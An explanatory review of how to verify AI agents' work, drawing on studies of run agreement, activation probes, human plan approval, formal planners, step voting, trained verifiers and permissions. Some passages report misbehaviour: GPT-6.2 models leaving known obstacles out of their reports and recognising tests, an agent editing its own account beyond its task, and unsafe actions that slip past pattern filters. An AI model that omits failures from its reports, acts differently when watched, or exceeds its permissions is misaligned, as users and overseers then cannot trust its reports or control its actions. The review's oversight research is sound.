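If an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide, its behaviour may be a better one. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave agents the same questions several times and measured how often their answers agreed. The questions required them to search for and combine several passages of text. Mehta compared agreement with the confidence that the agents stated after each run:

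| Discrimination | Agreement between runs | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

These figures are AUROC scores, the same measure of discrimination that the Princeton group uses. In a random pair of questions, one that GPT-5 got right and one that it got wrong, its runs agreed more on the right one about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Stated confidence would have picked out the right one 55% of the time. Combining the two was no better than using agreement alone.

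An agent could use this signal by answering only when three runs agree and passing the other questions to a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 81.5% of questions right in a single run. Its three runs agreed on 61.8% of questions, and 87.8% of those answers were correct. A company that accepted every single-run answer would accept 185 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. With the rule, it would accept about 75, but staff would have to handle 382 questions. The model would have answered roughly seven in ten of those correctly in a single run.

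That is a real improvement, but in each of the 75 remaining errors the agent gave the same wrong answer three times, like the steady agent in the earlier example, which always fails the same task. Mehta found that such consistent mistakes made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so checking for agreement catches a smaller share of errors from Claude, the more accurate and consistent model. The check raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy only slightly, from 72.2% to 73.4%.

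Consistency partly reflects the difficulty of the question, because agents tend to agree on easy questions and get them right. Once Mehta allowed for difficulty, the link between consistency and correctness became much weaker for GPT-5 and Llama and disappeared for Claude. A company may still find consistency useful for deciding which jobs to check, but it shouldn't assume that low consistency identifies mistakes rather than hard questions.

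Repeated runs are harder to use when the agent changes something, such as by buying a plane ticket. To avoid buying three tickets, the software would have to stop each run before payment and compare the chosen flights. Even then, one run could affect another, for example by holding the last cheap seat. Mehta's agents avoided this problem because they only searched a fixed set of documents. Three runs also cost three times as much as one.

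### Readings from inside the model

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, may contain warning signs that don't appear in the text. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded these activations each time an agent chose an action and averaged them over the run. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict whether the run had succeeded from this average. Another method measured how much the activations changed from one stage of the run to the next.

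They tested three open models on command-line, database and Python tasks. The better of the two methods had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, depending on the model and task. The average probability that the model assigned to its own tokens scored only 0.45 to 0.70. A more elaborate method, which tracked these probabilities through the run, came closer, scoring 0.03 to 0.14 below the internal readings.

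The scores look better than Mehta's, but the tasks and models were different, so the comparison means little. The three models had only about 7 to 14 billion parameters, and no run lasted more than ten turns. The method also requires runs already marked as successes or failures, and access to the model's activations, which customers using closed models don't have. Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each predictor on the same kind of task, so one built for database queries might not work for bookings.

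The predictor may simply recognise hard tasks, so a successful prediction doesn't show that the agent "knows" it has failed. Because the predictor averages over the whole run, its warning would come after the agent had paid for the ticket. A predictor that used only the steps before payment would be more helpful, but it would have less information.

### Obstacles missing from the report

Users seldom read an agent's full trajectory. They read its closing report, which may leave out a problem the agent met. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' safety report, lists this among OpenAI's main findings. The safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026),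 covers the subject in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

The increase appeared in two tests with obstacles such as a missing file. Suppose a booking agent can't open the document with the company's travel rules, books an employee's flight anyway and reports that the flight is booked. The report is true, but it gives the employee no reason to check whether the fare was allowed. Better calibration wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the error message is already in the agent's record but doesn't make it into the report.

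According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A company that uses the models in another harness would need to add its own instructions or have the software list failed tool calls at the end of every report.

OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested. If a model reports more fully when it recognises a test, its reports to ordinary users will leave out more than its reports in tests did. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

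### What makes people trust an answer

People have even less information than the model does for judging its output. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. When they saw the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

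They also distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers distinguished them much better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. So the models' computations contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations did not convey it.

The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. An answer might begin "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Confident wording and longer explanations both made people more confident. The long explanations, which had a median length of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, didn't help people pick out the wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

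Users may therefore trust an agent more when it justifies its plan at length, even if the justification gives them no better reason to. However, the participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge of the questions. A human travel agent might well find the flaw in an AI agent's long justification for a fare.

The same experiment points to a partial remedy. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People evidently notice when a model expresses doubt.

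Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, though. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone much if they can't work out a better one. An agent's user, however, can often withhold approval until somebody has checked the plan. Deciding when the agent should express doubt would be harder, because token probabilities were a much weaker guide in Mammen and colleagues' multi-step tasks. Agreement between trial runs might be a better guide.

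### People approving plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including paying by credit card and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct individual actions, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

Three of the six plans were sound and three were flawed. The researchers counted trust as well placed when a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, trust was well placed for about 87% of the sound plans but only 13% of the flawed ones, which implies that they trusted about 87% of sound and flawed plans alike. The two sets aren't perfectly comparable because the flawed plans all belonged to the riskier tasks. However, people tended to be less trusting when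 they saw more risk, which should have made them more likely to distrust the flawed plans.

Approval of this kind gives no protection. Suppose that 80% of an agent's plans are sound. If its user approves 87% of the sound plans and 87% of the flawed ones, then 80% of the approved plans are sound, exactly as before:

0.8 × 0.87 / (0.8 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.87) = 0.8

If the user approved only 30% of the flawed plans, the share would rise to 92%. An approval button makes the process safer only in this second case, although it makes the process look safer in both.

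Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. One flawed plan put two actions into a single step, which led the agent to miss a payment. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But people also edited the three sound plans, whose average quality scores fell from the top score of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

Supervising individual steps helped more in one task, where the agent had a good plan for choosing an itinerary but often selected one that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, 6% got the right result when the agent acted alone and 23% when they could correct its actions. The rest of the supervised group got a wrong result even though they could compare the agent's choice with the request. People involved in both planning and execution reported a heavier mental workload.

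The participants had little at stake, since they were paid workers using a simulation, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. Somebody spending their own €280 would probably check the ticket more carefully. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), an exploratory study, had more encouraging results. In a formal planning problem, a plan's correctness had the largest influence on how much people trusted it and how accurately they judged it. People can check such a plan against explicit rules, which is much harder to do with a flight booking.

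He and colleagues found little evidence that people learn to check an agent's work as they gain experience. Participants who reported more experience with automatic assistants trusted the agent more, and their trust in its results was slightly less well placed (a weak correlation of −0.2). But a session of about half an hour can't show what someone learns from using the same agent for months, particularly if they have had to deal with the consequences of its mistakes.

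## How far checks outside the model can make up for its errors

If neither an agent nor its user reliably notices a bad plan, a separate check might. Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts. For example, memory chips occasionally flip a bit, so some computers store extra bits that let them detect and correct the error. The same approach is attractive for language models because it doesn't require them to understand their plans, and a model that is often wrong can still be useful if something else catches its mistakes in time.

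How far an outside check can make up for a model's errors depends largely on whether the check is sound, meaning that it never passes an invalid plan. VAL, a program that checks PDDL plans, is sound for the problem it receives. Most other checks let some errors through, which matters most on hard problems, where fewer of the model's plans are valid. Suppose a check passes every valid plan and one in ten invalid plans. If 80% of a model's plans are valid, almost 98% of the plans that pass are valid. If only 10% of its plans are valid, that share falls to about 53%.

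### Proposing and testing

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can't plan alone, and in a 2024 paper they proposed a design called LLM-Modulo. The model writes a candidate plan, and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action's preconditions hold or whether the plan stays within a budget. Soft critics, which may be language models, assess style and preference. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

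For the Oslo trip, a hard critic could add the €45 bag fee to the €270 fare and report that the €315 total exceeds the €300 limit. The model could then use that result to propose the €280 flight instead. People take no part in this inner loop. An expert helps write the rules once for each domain, and the user clarifies the request once for each problem.

With VAL as the critic, GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of Logistics problems, but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 is obsolete, but the pattern is still informative. It solved about a third of ordinary Blocksworld problems in one attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 15 attempts would have solved over 99% of them. GPT-4 evidently kept failing on the same problems, even after VAL had rejected its plans. A sound critic can keep incorrect plans from being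 used, but the model still has to produce a correct one.

The design also improved results on a travel-planning test with budgets and common-sense requirements, such as visiting a variety of attractions. With the best prompting methods, GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded only 0.7% of the time. Adding critics raised this about sixfold within ten rounds, but roughly 96% of the plans still failed. Kambhampati and colleagues found that language models could write working code for many of the critics. A mistake in that code would let bad plans through, but a person can review each critic once instead of every plan.

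### A model checking its own plans

Having a model criticize its own work would take much less effort than using an outside checker, but Kambhampati and colleagues see no reason to expect good criticism from a model unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers. The argument for self-criticism is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a model that plans badly might still check well. Kambhampati and colleagues reject this argument because, they say, a task's computational complexity is irrelevant if the model retrieves approximate matches from its training text.

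In tests on graph colouring, where the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse than those from a single attempt, because it rejected correct colourings and then settled on wrong ones.

More recent results on self-critique are better. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave models the rules of the domain and told them to check each action's preconditions and work out the resulting state. When a model found a fault, it tried again using the failed plan and its own criticism. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 49.8% to 89.3% with no outside help, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68% to 89.5%. When Gemini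 checked each plan five times and took the majority verdict, it did almost as well as when the plan validator VAL checked the plans.

These models date from October 2024, so the general claim that models can't usefully check their plans was already too strong then. But the conditions were favourable because the prompt stated every rule. On Logistics problems with up to eight packages, the score rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%. A smaller model, Gemma-2 27B, didn't improve on Blocksworld. Code review has no comparable list of rules, which may be why the reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely tell good changes from bad ones.

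When VAL rejects a plan, the user knows not to carry it out. With self-criticism, Gemini's remaining errors included plans it had approved, so a user would have had no warning about them.

### Handing the planning to a planner

In another design, the language model translates the request into PDDL and a classical planner does the planning. In La Malfa and colleagues' system, a language model turns the request into a structured description and then into PDDL files. Other modules repair the files for up to four rounds, using error messages from a validator. A planner then solves the problem, and a language model translates the plan back into English.

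| Problems solved | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots (moving crates) | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Renamed Logistics | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Calendar scheduling | 83% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| Meeting planning | 85% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
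| Trip planning | 5% | 3% | 98% | 98% |

On the first four tasks, the planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's scores but did not change Gemini 3 Flash's, which had almost no room to rise. The comparison with o1-preview suggested that GPT-5.4's scores without the planner are suspiciously low, so its gains probably overstate how much a planner helps. The planner hardly helped either model on the last three tasks. La Malfa and colleagues think these tasks are more about satisfying constraints than finding a sequence of actions, and that PDDL is a poor fit for them.

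A planner guarantees only that its plan solves the problem in the file. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that planners and validators reliably expose some translation errors, such as undeclared objects or facts whose absence from the starting state makes the problem unsolvable. A missing requirement is more dangerous because it usually makes the problem easier to solve. If the translation of the Oslo request leaves out the checked bag, the planner will accept the €270 fare and VAL will confirm that the plan is valid, even though the traveller will have to pay €315.

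In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) measured how often task files written by a model pass outside checks without matching a reference version. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the domain file and up to three attempts to write a task file that passed a parser, a check against the domain's rules, a planner, VAL and a language-model critic. On problems involving time or quantities, 50% of the files passed every check but didn't match the reference. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised that share to 67%.

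A mismatch with the reference doesn't prove the file is wrong, because the same task can have more than one correct description. The researchers therefore compared 24 files with the original requests by hand. The critic had accepted 12 of them, three of which misrepresented the request. It had rejected the other 12, but eight were faithful. It was right 13 times out of 24, about as often as random guessing would be. The sample is small and GPT-4.1 mini is a weak model, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also produced many files that passed the checks without matching the reference.

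Repairs can also introduce errors. On one group of classical problems, the share of files matching the reference fell from 67% to 57% during the repair loop because the model changed files that were already correct.

The choice of formal language also matters. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) reports that the files models wrote in PDDL 2.1, a planning language that covers time and quantities, contained 99% of the right actions but only about 10% of the dependencies between them. The planner could still solve such a file, but its plan might skip required work. Having the model first restate the problem in structured English raised accuracy from 0.1% to 79.3%. Three of the four models scored above 94% on large problems when they wrote instead for a constraint solver, whose format requires less extra detail.

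Models do much better when they have little to translate. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had six models translate only goals, which video-game testers had written in informal language. All six got more than 92% right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 96%. Some of the remaining errors came from ambiguous wording, which no planner can resolve.

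### Voting on every step

MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab, compares a model's answers with each other instead of using a validator. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi in 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. By the pⁿ rule, a model that got 99.9% of moves right would have had practically no chance of doing so.

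MAKER sends the model a separate request for each move. The prompt contains a general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The software keeps sampling answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other, then uses the position from that answer in the next prompt. The model never sees the rest of the history, so a long record of earlier mistakes can't mislead it.

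The chance that voting picks the right answer has a simple formula. Let each vote be right with probability *p*, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer. If the right answer wins after *w* wrong votes, it must have received *w + k* right ones. The probability of any particular sequence like this is

pʷ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)ʷ

Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Its probability is

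pʷ × (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ

The first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second. This ratio doesn't depend on *w*, so it holds for every such pair and therefore for the total chances of a right and a wrong result. Since one answer eventually wins, the two totals add up to 1, and

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

When *k* is 1, this is just *p*. The chance of getting all *s* steps right is this expression raised to the power *s*. For the 20-disk puzzle and a model that gets 99% of moves right, the results are:

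| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds about a third to the cost and makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at this accuracy a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

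Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini with *k* = 3. Its error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, and at that rate the formula gives about a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. They chose a small model because it was cheaper. Some larger reasoning models would have cost more even if they had never made a mistake and needed only one vote per move.

The design depends on knowing the steps in advance. The prompt told the model which strategy to follow, so the experiment tested execution, not planning, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They have also tried a version in which agents divide up the task themselves, and got promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

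The steps also have to be small. Two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and exact matches become rare when each answer covers many moves. By the researchers' cost formula, with 99% accuracy and the same lead, asking for 100 moves at a time multiplies the cost by about 2.7, and asking for 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

Voting also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. Suppose that on one move the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, and with a ten-vote lead it wins less than 2% of the time. Requiring a larger lead therefore makes the result worse, and a single such move is enough to ruin a million-move run.

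The formula also treats votes as independent, but a model can err repeatedly on the same prompt. In the 20-disk run, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding badly formatted answers and any over 750 tokens. Answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, so length was a useful sign that an answer might be wrong.

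Repeated mistakes are a bigger problem in less uniform work, such as Mehta's research questions, where most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were consistent. If a booking agent always misreads "total price", voting across its runs would still choose the wrong fare.

### Training a model to find mistakes

A verifier can also be a model that reads an agent's run and judges whether it went wrong. When Rahman and colleagues had six leading models look for the first mistake in a run, the best judge found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software repairs and 32.3% of failed terminal tasks. Judges often came close, and GPT-5.5's score on software repairs rose from 22% to 49% when answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct.

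Deciding only whether a run contained a mistake was easier, but the judges made very different errors. On software repairs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine, so a company using it would waste time on good work. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed about two-thirds of the faulty runs.

The researchers then trained Scout, a verifier with only 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. They first trained it on explanations that Gemini 3 Flash had written with access to the correct labels. They then had Scout judge runs itself and rewarded it for accuracy. On faulty runs, most of this reward depended on the share of correct steps it recognised multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught. A verifier that called every step correct would get zero for this part of the reward, whereas averaging the two shares would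 give it half.

Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges. It could also improve an agent's results by choosing among several finished attempts at the same task:

| Tasks solved | Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

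The gain on Terminal-Bench is impressive, but it amounts to only seven or eight more tasks solved out of 89. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal work, which probably helped. On software repair, Scout finished only 1.2 points ahead of the best single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 76.8% in one attempt. Scout was not trained on biological data analysis, but using it to choose among attempts at those tasks raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

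This method needs about five complete runs for each terminal task and three for each repair, and it can't help if every attempt fails. Like checking for agreement between runs, it is better suited to work that can be thrown away, such as code, than to purchases. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could stop an agent at its first mistake. That would suit bookings better, but choosing among finished runs doesn't test whether a verifier can do this.

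### What a second agent can add

Many systems divide a task among specialist agents and have another agent review the result. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) shows that the reviewer's access to information limits what it can fix. In the paper's example, a service centre has twelve appointments but staff for only eleven. Each appointment's record may name an outside provider who could take it. Specialist agents read the records and send short reports to a coordinator. If a specialist reports that a provider is available but doesn't give the name, the coordinator can't book that provider without opening the record, however carefully it reasons.

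Ao and colleagues divide the chance of a wrong decision into two parts:

chance of error = V(H) + e(H)

*H* is the information available, V(H) is the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve with it, and e(H) is the additional error from using it badly. A reviewer who rereads the same reports can reduce only e(H). Going back to the original records changes *H*, so it can also reduce V(H).

The researchers tested this on eight assignments. The first agent got five right, and so did a reviewer with the same reports. A reviewer that could open the records got all eight right after reading an average of 2.25 more records. Eight cases are a small sample, but the researchers also calculated that the first agent had already made the best possible use of its reports, so a reviewer with the same reports could not do better.

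Agents usually make poor use of the information they have. Wang and colleagues found that most failed runs contained evidence against the error, so rereading the record can help catch it. But an agent that reviews bookings should also be able to open the airline's baggage terms. If it sees only the first agent's note that the total is €270, it cannot find the missing €45.

### Permissions, approvals and rollback

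Narrow permissions limit damage even when the model, the plan and the reviewer are all wrong. In the simulated company where an agent renamed its own account, editing the user directory wasn't part of the task, and a rule against it would have prevented the change. But the rule wouldn't have helped the agent find Alex Turner. Similarly, a €300 spending cap blocks the €315 purchase but allows a €280 ticket for the wrong day.

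Permissions work best when they list what an agent may do. An agent can more easily get past software that looks for dangerous commands, even by accident. When Rahman and colleagues searched their runs for suspicious text patterns, the search missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

Approval steps require a person to approve the agent's request before it takes effect. They help only if the person can recognise a bad request, and the people in He and colleagues' study trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones. An approval screen for a flight booking would be more useful if it showed the dates, baggage terms and final price directly from the airline's system, because a summary from the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

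Rollback, which restores an earlier state, works well for files and databases that the company controls and has backed up, but it can't undo outside effects such as payments or bookings. Reversing those takes a new action, such as cancelling a booking, and the other party has to allow it. Restoring the agent to an earlier state can also bring back the cause of the failure. Wang and colleagues judged that rollback would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs, mainly because in most of the others the agent would have followed the same faulty plan, brief or stopping rule again.

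They also estimated how many of the 95 failures other controls could have reached:

| Control | Failures within reach |
|---|---|
| An independent judge who reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside system before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that make no progress | 40% |
| Requiring a source for every stored fact | 38% |
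| Human review | 33% |

These figures are rough upper limits. Claude estimated them from finished records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The first row assumes that the judge notices the evidence, which Rahman and colleagues' tests suggest is optimistic. Hardly any of the runs changed an outside system, so the figures are also weak evidence of how much harm permissions and approvals can prevent.

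### Where sound checks exist and what they cost

A task has a sound check only if somebody can write down exactly what counts as correct, and the check guarantees only that those written conditions are met.

| Task | Check | Is it sound? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in a formal language | Validator such as VAL | Yes, for the problem in the file | Writing the file correctly |
| Budget, date or capacity limit | Short program | Yes, if its data are right | Writing down every limit |
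| Booking or database change | Reading the record back | Yes, for whether the record exists | One more request per action |
| Software | Tests | No, they cover only some cases | Writing and running the tests |
| Small steps with one right answer | Voting | No | Three or four model requests per step |
| Long task that can be repeated safely | Trained verifier | No | Several full runs, plus labelled runs for training |
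| Advice, research or an unusual request | Expert review | No | The expert's time |

Running a sound check usually takes little compute compared with running the model, and most of the effort goes into stating the task precisely. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that once the task has been stated this way, a classical planner is often more efficient than LLM-Modulo. They see more use for LLM-Modulo in work like planning space missions, where no single program covers everything and the most each critic can establish is that it found no fault in the plan.

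The Oslo booking falls between these cases. Programs can check the dates and the total price, enforce the spending cap, and confirm afterwards that the reservation exists. They can't check a preference the traveller never mentioned, such as not wanting to leave at 5 a.m. The agent would have to ask about such preferences before it pays.
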